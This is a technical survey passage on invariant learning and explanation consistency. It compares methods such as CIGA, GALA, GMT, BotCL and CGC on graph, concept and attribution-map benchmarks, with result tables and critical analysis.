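### Results on motif graphs

The main artificial test, Spurious-Motif, comes from *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022). Each graph joins one of three motifs (house, cycle or crane) to one of three bases (tree, ladder or wheel), and the label is the motif. The bias is the probability that a motif appears with its usual base, so a bias of 0.33 means no correlation. Chen and colleagues added a harder version with mixed shifts, in which the node features also match the label with that probability. They trained on 3,000 graphs per class and removed the bias from the test graphs.

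The table gives test accuracy on the mixed-shift version. ASAP is an existing network that learns which parts of a graph to keep. DIR comes from the paper that introduced the dataset. It joins the extracted part of one graph to the remainder of another and penalises differences in the loss between remainders.

| Method | Extracts a subgraph | Contrastive loss | Bias 0.33 | Bias 0.60 | Bias 0.90 |
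|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | no | 58.2% | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | no | yes | 65.8% | 59.3% | 41.6% |
| ASAP | yes | no | 66.9% | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| DIR | yes | no | 67.3% | 51.7% | 38.6% |
| CIGAv1 | yes | yes | 74.4% | 64.5% | 49.0% |
| CIGAv2 | yes | yes | 72.4% | 70.8% | 54.3% |

Ordinary training on shuffled data, which removes the shift altogether, reached 88.7%. CIGAv2 closes about a quarter of the gap at the highest bias.

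Chen and colleagues infer that neither contrastive training nor subgraph extraction is enough alone. The claim about contrastive training fits the results in the hardest setting, where Correct-n-Contrast, which uses a first model's predictions to choose pairs, does no better than ERM. The evidence about extraction is weaker. ASAP extracts subgraphs without a contrastive loss, yet it scores slightly higher than CIGAv1 at a bias of 0.90 and is within 4 points of CIGAv2. Over five runs, the standard deviation was about 5 points for ASAP and CIGAv2 and about 10 for CIGAv1. ASAP also selects subgraphs differently from CIGA, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

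Some of CIGA's advantage comes from something other than removing spurious correlation. CIGAv2 beats ERM by 13 points at a bias of 0.90, but it still wins by 14 points at a bias of 0.33, where there is no spurious correlation to remove. The datasets also contain a shift in graph size, which may account for part of CIGAv2's lead.

It also helped that the researchers chose the settings α and β using validation graphs that, like the test graphs, had no bias. A developer with only biased data could not do this.

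### Results on real graphs

The most realistic tests come from DrugOOD, a benchmark for predicting whether a molecule binds to a target protein. The test molecules differ from the training molecules in assay (the laboratory test that measured them), scaffold (the core structure) or size. The score for these tasks is the probability that the model ranks a random binding molecule above a random non-binding one, so random guessing scores 50%. The other rows show accuracy. The two text datasets represent each sentence as a graph of words.

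| Task | ERM | Correct-n-Contrast | CIGAv2 | ERM on shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, new assays | 71.8% | 72.4% | 73.2% | 85.6% |
| Drugs, new scaffolds | 68.9% | 67.2% | 69.7% | 84.7% |
| Drugs, new sizes | 66.7% | 65.8% | 67.8% | 85.8% |
| Colored MNIST as graphs | 14.0% | 12.2% | 44.9% | 62.1% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 43.9% | 42.8% | 45.3% | 48.2% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 60.8% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 64.2% |

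On the drug tasks, CIGAv2 gains about 1 point over ERM and closes only 5 to 10% of the gap to shuffled data. It also takes 46 seconds for each pass through the scaffold data, compared with 8 for ERM.

The largest gain is on Colored MNIST, but the task has two labels, so 44.9% accuracy is worse than guessing. CIGAv1 averaged 19.8% there, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Results like these are expected when the spurious feature predicts the label better than the causal one does.

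CIGA did better on changes in graph size. The researchers trained on the smaller half of the graphs in four molecule and protein datasets and tested on the largest tenth. They measured the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. It averaged 0.20 for ERM, 0.25 for the best method designed for size shifts, 0.29 for CIGAv1 and 0.27 for CIGAv2.

### Choosing pairs of subgraphs

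In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023), much of the CIGA team later examined the assumption about variation within a class. They built graphs from a motif and a base, and varied how often the motif and the base each agreed with the label. Their version has three classes. The table gives test accuracy, and GALA is the method they propose.

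| Method | Motif 80%, base 60% | Motif 80%, base 70% | Motif 80%, base 90% | Motif 70%, base 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| Extraction without contrast | 83.8% | 83.1% | 53.4% | 38.3% |
| CIGA | 84.0% | 83.2% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |

In this experiment, the assumption behind CIGA's contrastive loss holds when the motif is the better predictor, and adding the loss to subgraph extraction then improves accuracy by only 0.2 points. When the base is the better predictor, the assumption fails. The loss then adds about 5 points, but CIGA is still far less accurate than in the first two columns.

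GALA keeps CIGA's extractor but changes how the pairs are chosen. It trains a first model with ERM and then applies Correct-n-Contrast's rule to subgraphs, so that the first model's prediction differs between anchor and positive but matches between anchor and negative. In the small example with a 70% motif and a 90% base, the first model would predict from the base. Every negative would therefore share the anchor's base and no positive would, whereas the motif would match in 58% of positives and 42% of negatives. Extracting the motif would lower the loss, and extracting the base would raise it.

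The change matters most on the graph version of Colored MNIST, where GALA scored 68.9% and CIGA 15.8%. On six drug tasks, GALA beat CIGA by 0.2 to 4 points. CIGA beat ERM on three of these tasks and lost to it on the other three.

No choice of pairs can reveal which piece is stable if the data do not contain that information. Suppose the motif agrees with the label 80% of the time in two environments, while the base agrees 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In the pooled data, both agree 80% of the time. A dataset in which the base is stable and the motif varies would look the same when pooled, so a method without environment labels must fail on one of them. Chen and colleagues prove this and therefore require that the two pieces differ in how strongly they predict the label. They also require the training environments to reveal the variation in every spurious part.

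But these two conditions are not sufficient. If the motif agrees with the label 80% of the time and the base 60%, the pooled data still look the same whichever piece is stable. The theorem for GALA also requires that the graphs the first model gets right and those it gets wrong do not share the spurious pattern. This is plausible if the first model relies on the spurious part, but nobody can confirm that from the pooled data.

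### Do the extracted subgraphs match the true motif?

All these results measure how well the model predicts. A model could also predict well from a subgraph that contains only part of the motif, or more than the motif. For CIGA, Chen and colleagues published pictures of extracted subgraphs but did not measure how often the subgraphs were right. This can be measured on Spurious-Motif, where the true motif is known.

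*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed comparison, although it leaves out CIGA. It covers DIR, GSAT and the paper's own method, GMT, among others. It measures the probability that a random edge of the true motif scores higher than a random edge outside it, so 50% is chance.

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduces GSAT, which gives each edge a probability of being kept and drops edges at random during training. A penalty limits how much information gets through, so an edge is kept consistently only if it helps the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. GSAT does not fix the size of the explanation. Miao and colleagues point out that a fixed size suits molecules badly, since the groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single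 chlorine atom to a group with ten carbon atoms.

GMT corrects an error in how methods such as GSAT use edge probabilities. The correct prediction is the average over many randomly sampled subgraphs, but GSAT gives the classifier a single graph in which each edge is weighted by its probability. In a two-layer network, a message can travel along an edge and back, which squares the weight. An edge with a probability of 0.5 then contributes 0.25, although the average over sampled subgraphs is 0.5. GMT samples subgraphs and averages the predictions, then freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier.

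The table gives the test accuracy and the match with the true motif. GIN and PNA are types of graph neural network. PGExplainer is a method that explains a network after training.

| Method | Match, bias 0.5 | Match, bias 0.9 | Accuracy, bias 0.5 | Accuracy, bias 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN with ERM, explained by PGExplainer | 69.5% | 72.3% | 39.9% | 38.6% |
| GIN with DIR | 78.2% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 37.6% |
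| GIN with GSAT | 74.5% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 45.4% |
| GIN with GMT | 85.5% | 73.5% | 60.1% | 55.8% |
| PNA with GSAT | 79.8% | 80.7% | 68.4% | 51.5% |
| PNA with GMT | 88.3% | 85.3% | 72.0% | 67.9% |

A strong bias can make both the explanations and the predictions unreliable. DIR's subgraphs match the motif well at a bias of 0.5 but no better than chance at 0.9. The 2023 analysis by Chen, Bian and colleagues suggests a reason. If DIR's extractor mistakes the base for the motif, each recombined graph keeps its base and its label but gets a random motif. The motif in these graphs is unrelated to the label, so further training reinforces the mistake.

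Good explanations do not always come with good predictions. At a bias of 0.9, the PNA network with GSAT scores motif edges higher than other edges 80.7% of the time but classifies only 51.5% of graphs correctly. The same network with ERM, which extracts no subgraph, classifies 61.4% correctly.

A high match also does not show that an explanation is faithful. The GIN network trained with ERM is right 38.6% of the time on a three-class task, so it can hardly be making good use of the motif. Yet PGExplainer's explanation of that network matches the motif better than the subgraphs from DIR or GSAT do. A faithful explanation of a network that relies on the base should point to the base, so a match with the true cause is evidence about faithfulness only if the network predicts well from that cause.

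Even the better explanations contain many wrong edges. In the GIN network with GMT at a bias of 0.9, only about two of the five highest-scoring edges belong to the motif.

Most of GMT's gain in accuracy with GIN comes from the new classifier. At a bias of 0.9, retraining the classifier raised GMT's accuracy from 46.8%, about the same as GSAT's, to 55.8%. The extractor stayed the same, so the original classifier had been making poor use of the subgraphs it received. When Chen and colleagues randomised the edge scores, GSAT's predictions changed less than GMT's, although such perturbation tests have flaws.

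Later work reports further problems with extracted subgraphs. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* finds that such networks give inconsistent explanations when trained from different random seeds. It attributes this to weak limits on explanation size, which let unnecessary edges through, and finds that combining several models reduces the problem. *MetaGMT* (Bhattacharya, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GMT can still base its explanations on spurious correlations.

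### Other ways to find the stable part

Three alternatives to CIGA question different parts of its design.

The first objection is that a subgraph may be the wrong form of explanation. *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* (2023) argues that some properties of a molecule cannot be determined from part of its structure. It also notes that CIGA applies only to tasks with a single class label per graph, so it cannot predict a quantity or several properties at once. The paper's method, iMoLD, encodes the whole molecule and separates stable from spurious information in each dimension of the node vectors. This is more flexible, but it does not produce a set of bonds that a chemist can inspect directly.

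Another objection is that methods that look for stable features may find only some of them. If one functional group is enough to predict the label in training, a network may not learn the others, and it may then fail on a molecule that lacks that group. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity*, tested this by attaching three stable subgraphs to each training graph. At test time, they removed two of the three subgraphs from correctly classified graphs and recorded how much the predicted probability of the right class changed. It changed least for their own method, LIRS, which scored about 0.15 on their measure of distance from no change. Four other methods, which did not include CIGA, scored between 0.21 and 0.36.

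LIRS uses contrastive training to learn the spurious features, which it then removes, whereas CIGA uses it to learn the stable ones. It trains an encoder to make each node's embedding agree with the embedding of the whole graph, which favours the spurious part, especially when the stable part is small. To strengthen this tendency, LIRS uses GSAT to estimate which nodes are stable and trains the encoder to reduce agreement for those nodes, but only if removing them changes the prediction by more than a set amount. It then groups the graphs of each class by their spurious features and trains the final network with more weight on the rare groups.

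Yao and colleagues report that LIRS outperforms the next best method by up to 25.5%. However, they also show that the more nodes GSAT misidentifies, the further LIRS's training objective departs from the intended one.

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduces IDG. This method replaces CIGA's assumption about variation within a class with the assumption that the causal subgraph changes less between environments than any other part of the graph. Since environment labels are missing, IDG has to estimate this change indirectly. The researchers found that the more a graph differs from a trained network's training data, the shorter the vector the network produces for it. IDG therefore trains the extractor to choose subgraphs with long vectors. According to the paper, it consistently outperforms earlier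 methods on two benchmarks.

The assumption suits cases in which new environments bring new surroundings, such as unfamiliar scaffolds around a familiar functional group. It fails in the house and hexagon example. The two labels are equally common there, so half of the graphs in every environment contain a hexagon, and only the label that goes with it changes. Neither the distribution of bases nor that of motifs shifts, so IDG's criterion cannot distinguish the two. Vector length is unlikely to help either, because the network was trained on as many hexagons as houses.

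## How is the loss applied to learned concepts?

A learned concept can represent a property such as colour, even when the colour is on the same pixels as the shape. A contrastive loss on concept vectors could in principle remove redness from the explanation of a digit and keep the loop and the stroke. Sinha and colleagues trained a network with such a loss, but their loss compares altered copies of one image. Other terms in their objective pull the classes together.

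### A network that predicts from concepts

The design extends the self-explaining neural network, which learns concepts from the classification task without any concept labels. It has five parts:

1. The concept network turns an image x into a list of numbers F(x), one for each concept.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from those numbers.
3. The relevance network, which also receives the whole image, gives each concept a score. The list of scores is H(x).
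4. The aggregation network A multiplies each concept by its score and makes a prediction from the products.
5. The selection network T makes a second prediction from the concepts alone, which favours concepts that are useful in themselves.

The final prediction is a weighted sum:

ŷ = ω₁ · A(F(x) ⊙ H(x)) + ω₂ · T(F(x))

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry. For pictures of objects, the researchers set ω₁ to 0.8 and ω₂ to 0.2.

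The loss terms that make explanations similar act only on the concepts, not on the relevance network's scores, so two images with identical concept vectors can still get different predictions because of their colour. Suppose a red 9 and a green 9 both have concept values of 0.9 for a loop and 0.8 for a stroke. If the relevance scores are (1, 0) for red images and (0, 1) for green ones, the products are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.8), and the aggregation network can use them to tell the colours apart.

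### Which terms pull a class together

Three terms make concept vectors similar:

| Term | What it makes similar | Connects environments |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | Altered copies of one image | No |
| Prototype term | Each image and the prototype of its class | Yes |
| Same-class term | Images of one class in one environment | No |

The contrastive loss is a version of SimCLR's self-supervised loss. In the main text, the negatives come from any other image, possibly of the same class, but in a figure caption they come only from other classes. If the negatives include images of the same class, the contrastive loss pushes two images of chairs apart, for example, while the other two loss terms pull them together.

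A prototype is an average concept vector for a class. Sinha and colleagues compute it from five images from the source environment, which supplies most of the training data, and one image from the target environment, where they will test the model:

prototype = μ · (average over source images) + (1 − μ) · (average over target images)

Training penalises the distance between each image's concept vector and the prototype of its class. This penalty is the only loss term that directly connects a photograph of a chair with a drawing of one. Training also updates the prototypes after every step, and a higher μ keeps them closer to the source.

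The reconstruction loss works against these terms because it favours concepts that keep details of the environment. For example, the decoder can rebuild a drawing accurately only if the concepts record that the image is a drawing.

### What each term adds

Office-Home, one of the test datasets, contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four environments: art, clipart, product pictures and real-world photographs. Sinha and colleagues trained on many images from one environment and three labelled images per class from another, then tested on the second. The experiment therefore measures adaptation to an environment included in training, not generalisation to an unseen one.

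The table gives test accuracy. The last column averages all 12 combinations of source and target.

| Training | Art to clipart | Photographs to clipart | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 54.0% | 55.7% | 66.2% |
| Concept network alone | 52.5% | 55.7% | 66.1% |
| With prototypes | 55.2% | 56.1% | 65.6% |
| With contrastive loss, prototype weight zero | 53.3% | 58.3% | 66.1% |
| With both | 58.7% | 60.2% | 67.3% |

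Adding the contrastive loss to the prototypes raised accuracy by 3.5 points from art to clipart and by 4.1 points from photographs to clipart. The average gain over all 12 combinations was 1.6 points. Part of that gain recovers accuracy lost when the prototypes were added. From product pictures to art, for example, the prototypes lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 58.1%, and the contrastive loss raised it to 62.1%.

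Neither addition improved the average on its own, but together they raised it by 1.2 points over the concept network alone. This may be because the alterations make the concepts less sensitive to colour and other surface details, so a prototype can more easily represent both a photograph and a drawing.

The gains on other datasets were also uneven. On DomainNet, a larger collection of object pictures, the contrastive loss added between 0.2 and 0.6 points in six of seven combinations and 3.0 points in the seventh. It added 3.9 points when the network moved from computer-rendered objects to photographs, and 1.1 points in the opposite direction. On digits it added at most 2 points, while the prototypes added up to 15. The tables omit the variation between runs, so gains of less than a point are weak evidence.

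Making explanations more alike can also lower accuracy. For transfer from art to clipart, raising the prototype weight from 0.1 to 1 cut the average distance between the target images' concept vectors and their prototypes from 0.32 to 0.01, but accuracy fell from 58.7% to 54.0%, the same as for an ordinary network. Average accuracy over all 12 source-target pairs fell to 64.6%.

### BotCL

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies a class-based contrastive loss directly to concepts. Its network, BotCL, uses an attention map to mark where each concept appears in the image, and turns each map into an activation between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A single linear layer predicts the class from these activations, with no relevance network to bypass them.

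To compare two images, BotCL rescales their activations to run from −1 to 1, giving vectors u and u′. The loss for the pair is:

- −log σ(u · u′) if the images have the same class
- −log [1 − σ(u · u′)] if they have different classes

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. With three concepts, two images with identical concepts have u · u′ = 3, which gives a loss of 0.05 if they belong to the same class and 3.05 if they do not. If two images of the same class differ in one concept, u · u′ is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Minimising the loss therefore pushes all images in a class towards the same concepts, whatever those concepts represent.

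Wang and colleagues compared this loss with the older approach of reconstructing the image from the concepts. The table gives accuracy on 200 bird species and on 200 classes from ImageNet.

| Method | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.1% | 78.6% |
| Original self-explaining network | 64.2% | 67.3% |
| BotCL with reconstruction | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| BotCL with contrastive loss | 74.0% | 79.5% |

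With the contrastive loss, the network explains its predictions through 50 concepts without losing accuracy on these tasks. Accuracy dropped with more than 200 classes, and training tended to fail when there were many concepts.

People could also recognise most of the concepts. When participants saw the regions a bird concept highlighted, they found a consistent visual element in 87% of responses, compared with 95% for regions the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. But a background can be as easy to recognise as a beak, so this result provides little evidence about whether the concepts are stable.

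An artificial test with known shapes is more informative about what a concept contains. Five shapes determined the label and ten others were noise. BotCL's concepts covered the relevant shapes well, but one concept often covered several shapes. The noise shapes appeared at random, so the test did not include a feature that correlated with the label in training but became unreliable later.

An activation can also encode more than whether a concept is present. Wang and colleagues found that BotCL's activations encoded information such as the area a concept occupied, and that accuracy fell when they forced the values closer to 0 or 1. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call this problem concept leakage. The activation of a concept that people recognise as a wing could similarly encode information about the background.

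Wang and colleagues did not test BotCL under a distribution shift. When Sinha and colleagues ran it on Office-Home, it averaged 64.9%, slightly below the ordinary network's 66.2%.

Recent concept models use contrastive losses for other comparisons. To learn how concepts relate to each other, *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) pairs each image with a graph of its own concepts, so its positives do not depend on class. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares concepts within an image and trains the network to score those related to the image's class above the rest. If someone lists water as a concept related to waterbirds, this loss would reinforce the spurious feature.

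### Why shared concepts can still be spurious

Sinha and colleagues measure explanation consistency as the number of concepts that two images of the same class share, divided by the number present in either image. If one image shows a loop, a stroke and redness, and the other shows a loop, a stroke and greenness, they share two of four concepts and the overlap is 0.5.

The table averages the overlap over eight target environments, four from DomainNet and four from Office-Home.

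| Method | Average concept overlap |
|---|---|
| Original self-explaining network | 0.27 |
| Concept network alone | 0.47 |
| With prototypes | 0.59 |
| With prototypes and contrastive loss | 0.60 |
| BotCL | 0.60 |

The contrastive loss changed the overlap by at most 0.02 in any environment, so nearly all the improvement came from the rest of the design. A small effect is expected because the loss compares copies of a single image.

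Concepts can have a high overlap and still include background features. If every cow in a dataset stands on pasture, a pasture concept is present in every image of a cow and raises the overlap. On the original Colored MNIST, a model whose only concepts are red and green would have an average overlap of 0.745 in the pooled training data and 0.82 in the test environment, where it is wrong 90% of the time. A model whose only concepts are the two shape classes would score 0.625 in both, so the measure favours the model that uses colour.

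Sinha and colleagues' results include a similar mismatch, in which high overlap did not indicate high accuracy. With MNIST as the target, BotCL had an overlap of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the original self-explaining network. Yet BotCL classified only 17% of the digits correctly after training mainly on one source and 38% after training on another, while the older network scored 73% and 92%. The researchers modified their small digit network to fit BotCL, which may explain its low accuracy.

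The number of concepts can make high overlap even easier. Sinha and colleagues use as many concepts as there are classes, so a network could assign one concept to each class. Two chairs would then share the "chair" concept perfectly, and the explanation would only restate the prediction. Their examples suggest that not every concept matched a single class, since one responded to round faces on both alarm clocks and rotary telephones.

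Background concepts are a known problem. Sinha and Zhang describe a model, trained on dashboard-camera images, whose concepts mostly represented the background and missed red lights and stop lights. *C-SENN* (2022) added contrastive learning to make such concepts easier to interpret. According to the survey, this reduced the problem somewhat, but the method also used an object detector, so the improvement cannot be credited to the contrastive loss alone.

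The problem is easier to fix when the concepts have names. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested two models on Waterbirds and found that both relied on background concepts. Retraining them with only the bird-related concepts raised accuracy on the hardest groups by 6 to 13 points. A developer can do this only after identifying which concepts describe the background, and overlap scores do not show this.

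### Written rationales

A language model can also write a rationale for a classification, and an encoder can turn that rationale into an embedding. Three text classifiers train on such embeddings, but a separate language model writes the rationales, so they do not explain the classifiers' own decisions.

*ToxiTrace* (2026), which detects toxic language in Chinese, comes closest to contrasting classes. A language model writes one explanation of why a sentence is toxic and another of why it is normal. The loss compares the sentence with both, and also uses explanations written for other toxic and non-toxic sentences. *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?* (2025) moves the embedding of a news story towards correct reasoning about it and away from incorrect reasoning. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) pairs a story and its rewritten versions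 with a single explanation, much as SimCLR pairs altered copies of an image.

An encoder can reduce losses like these without using the reasons given in an explanation. An explanation written to justify the label "toxic" will usually state that label, so the encoder can separate the classes by the stated label alone. No published experiment appears to apply a class-based contrastive loss to a model's own rationales and then test the model in a new environment.

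Studies without a contrastive loss give some indication of what to expect. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) tests models that write both a label and an explanation on datasets they were not trained on. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to identify animals in photographs from some camera locations and tests it on photographs from another. The table gives average accuracy over four test locations.

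| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 66.7% |
| Written reasoning only | 64.6% |
| Labels and written reasoning | 67.2% |
| Labels and reasoning, later replaced by the model's own correct reasoning | 70.7% |

Written reasoning helped only when combined with direct training on labels, and most of the gain came from reasoning the model had written itself. Xu and colleagues also found that, for the same animal, embeddings of the reasoning differed less between locations (0.099) than embeddings of the images did (0.239). They take this as evidence that the reasoning is less sensitive to the environment. But the texts follow a fixed format and end with a conclusion about the animal, which would make them similar even if the reasons differed.

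Training a rationale's embedding may also leave the text unfaithful. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models so that a simple classifier could recover a checked fact from the rationale's internal vectors. When the models explained computer code, the classifier was right 98.6% of the time, but the written explanations described unrelated algorithms. Their loss was not contrastive, but a contrastive loss on embeddings would have the same problem because it also acts on the vectors rather than the words.

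## How is the loss applied to attribution maps?

Three published designs combine attribution maps with a contrastive loss or a similarity penalty, but none simply pulls together the maps of images from the same class. Pulling them together is difficult mainly because a map records positions, and objects of the same class appear in different places in different images.

### How Grad-CAM produces a map

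All three designs use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It works on a late layer of the network, which consists of a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a small grid that records how strongly one feature is present at each position. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight for the class in question:

αₖ = (1 / Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

- y is the network's score for the class.
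- Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j).
- ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which the score rises as that value rises.
- Z is the number of positions, so αₖ is an average over the grid.

It then adds up the weighted feature maps at each position and replaces negative totals with zero:

M(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a layer has four positions and two feature maps, one for fur and one for sand. The photograph shows a dog on a beach, and the fur map has a weight of 0.5 for the class "dog". The last two columns show the attribution map for two different networks.

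| Position | Fur | Sand | Map if sand has weight −0.25 | Map if sand has weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The second network uses sand as evidence for a dog, and its map shows this. The first network uses sand as evidence against a dog, which is also a spurious rule, but its map is blank at the two positions that contain only sand. In networks such as ResNet-50, the weighted sums add up to the class score, apart from a constant, so sand lowers the first network's score from 3 to 0.5 without appearing in the map.

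A map can also show evidence in the wrong place. Each position in a late layer combines information from a large part of the image, so a network could record the presence of sand at the dog's position. The map would then highlight the dog even though the network relied on the sand.

### Why gradient descent can train a map

Every step in the calculation has a slope, except exactly where a total crosses zero, so a training program can work out how a small change in the network would change the map. For example, if a loss adds up the second network's map values at the two bottom positions, the total is 2. Gradient descent can reduce this total by changing both the weights and the features. Lowering the weight of sand by 0.01 reduces it by 0.08, and lowering the sand feature by 0.1 at one of these positions reduces it by 0.025.

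The first route takes more computation because αₖ is itself a derivative, so training has to compute the derivative of a derivative. CGC, one of the three designs, does this, and training a ResNet-50 takes about 100 hours instead of 70. Another, eX2L, treats αₖ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient of its penalty. The penalty can then change the features, but in a ResNet-50 it can't change the weights that the final layer gives them.

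### Why maps of the same class need not match

If a map has only two positions, left and right, a dog on the left gives (1, 0) and a dog on the right gives (0, 1). These two maps have a similarity of 0, although both are correct. A cat on the left gives (1, 0), the same map as the dog on the left.

A supervised contrastive loss on these raw maps would penalise correct maps. It would be lowest if the network highlighted the left side for every dog and the right side for every cat, wherever the animals were. A flexible network could do this, because positions in its late layers contain information from elsewhere in the image. The maps would then encode the class instead of the location of the evidence.

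Aligning the objects would not fully solve the problem. A network may recognise one dog by its face and another by its fur and tail, and both explanations are valid, as Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*.

The loss can avoid this problem by comparing the features in the highlighted region instead of the region's position. *Contrastive learning of Class-agnostic Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) uses a similar comparison to separate objects from backgrounds. Its network produces one map per image, which divides the image into foreground and background, and a contrastive loss compares the features of these regions across images. The method needs no class labels and is designed to locate objects rather than to explain a classifier.

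Someone could apply a class-based loss to the features of the highlighted region, but these features describe everything in that region. For a red 7, they would include redness, so the loss could again favour colour over shape.

The three designs use other ways to avoid comparing raw maps within a class. CGC, by Pillai and colleagues, compares each image with itself. ExCon (Zhang, Jang and colleagues, 2021) uses maps only to prepare images. eX2L, by Medina and colleagues, compares the maps that two classifiers produce for the same image. The first row of the table shows the plain version for comparison.

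| Method | What the loss compares | What it pulls together | What it pushes apart | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive loss on maps | Maps | Maps of the same class | Maps of different classes | Class |
| CGC | Maps | The maps of an image and its altered copy | Maps of different images, even of the same class | None |
| ExCon | Embeddings of images | Images of the same class, including masked ones | Images of different classes | Class |
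| eX2L | Maps from two classifiers | Nothing | The two maps of one image | Class and spurious feature |

CGC and eX2L also train a classifier in the usual way, which requires class labels. None of the three methods uses environment labels as such, although the spurious feature in eX2L can be environmental, such as the background.

### CGC: comparing an image with itself

If someone flips a photograph, the explanation should flip too. Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC) trains the network to behave this way:

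1. Compute the map of the original image for the class the network considers most likely.
2. Crop, rescale or flip this map.
3. Alter the image in the same way, and compute its map for the same class. This map is the positive.
4. Use the maps of the other altered images in the batch as negatives.

The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, with maps in place of embeddings:

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(Tᵢ(Mᵢ), M′ᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(Tᵢ(Mᵢ), M′ⱼ) / τ) ]

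- Tᵢ(Mᵢ) is the map of original image i after the alteration.
- M′ⱼ is the map of altered image j, so M′ᵢ is the positive.
- sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps with no highlighted area in common.

Training adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the ordinary classification loss.

The main measure was the share of the attribution map that falls inside a box drawn around the object. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The composite method, from earlier work by two of the same researchers, trains on images assembled from several others.

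| Training | Accuracy | Share of the map inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 54.8% |
| Composite images | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| CGC without negatives | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| CGC | 74.6% | 71.8% |

The negatives are essential because, without them, the network can satisfy the consistency requirement by spreading every map evenly over the image. An even map looks the same after any crop or flip. Weighting the loss too heavily also does harm. In a smaller network, a weight of 2 lowered the share inside the box to 52.6%, below the 54.5% from ordinary training.

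Even after CGC, the maps are far from fully consistent. With batches of 32 images and a temperature of 0.5, the loss would be 3.47 if all maps were identical and 1.65 if every map matched its positive perfectly and overlapped with no other. On new images, the ResNet-50's loss was 3.15 after ordinary training and 2.64 after CGC.

Evidence that CGC changes what the network uses is mixed. When Pillai and colleagues explained the same networks with a different attribution method, the share of attribution inside the box was 74.8% after ordinary training and 75.5% after CGC. Most of the 17-point gain seen with Grad-CAM may therefore be specific to that method. They also revealed each image's pixels in the order the Grad-CAM map ranked them and tracked the network's confidence. The average score rose from 0.486 to 0.522 with CGC, which suggests a modest gain in faithfulness.

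CGC also improved accuracy on tasks with very similar classes. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 85.7% for aircraft models and from 80.1% to 81.5% for bird species. With only five training images per bird species, it rose from 51.7% to 55.2%. On photographs of objects in unusual surroundings, such as a person riding a giraffe, the share of the map inside the box rose from 51.7% to 74.2%, but accuracy fell from 40.7% to 38.3%.

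The loss does not directly discourage reliance on spurious features. If a network recognises cows by their pasture, flipping the photograph also flips the pasture, and the attribution map flips with it. The positive is a copy of the image with the same background, so the pair offers no evidence that the background is unreliable. Li and colleagues later compared CGC in new environments with DRE, a method they designed for such settings.

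### ExCon: using maps to mask images

Random cropping can remove the object from a photograph and leave only its background, which then counts as a positive for the object's class. ExCon tries to avoid this by using the network's own maps to decide what to keep:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map of a training image with the current network.
2. Mask every pixel with a score below 0.5.
3. Check whether the network still classifies the masked image correctly. If it does, use the masked image and one randomly altered copy as the image's two versions. If not, use two randomly altered copies.
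4. Train the encoder with the supervised contrastive loss on the embeddings of all these versions.

Training alternates between the encoder and the classifier, so the maps change as the network learns. A variant, ExConB, also uses the masked images that the network misclassified. It labels them as background and adds them as negatives for every anchor.

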